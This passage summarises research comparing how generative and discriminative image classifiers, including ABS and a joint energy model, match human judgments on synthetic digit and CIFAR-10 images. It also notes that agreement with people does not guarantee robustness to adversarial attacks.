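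Golan and colleagues also checked whether something other than the generative approach could explain the result. ABS has a separate network for each digit, but giving a discriminative classifier ten separate networks did not make its judgments more like people's. A classifier using features from a network trained on photographs also agreed with people less than ABS did. ABS still agreed with people most when the search started from real digits instead of noise.

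On CIFAR-10, the best predictor of human judgements was a joint energy model, a hybrid of a generative and a discriminative classifier. A model of this type did very badly under AutoAttack, so a classifier that agrees with people on synthetic images does not necessarily have large attack distances. None of the classifiers fully explained the human ratings on either data set.

Neither group of researchers showed people the smallest adversarial images for ABS. In a direct test, raters would label those images without knowing the original digit, and researchers would count how often the raters disagree or hesitate. The existing results suggest that ABS recognises digits in a more human-like way than discriminative networks do, but can still miss changes that people see clearly.
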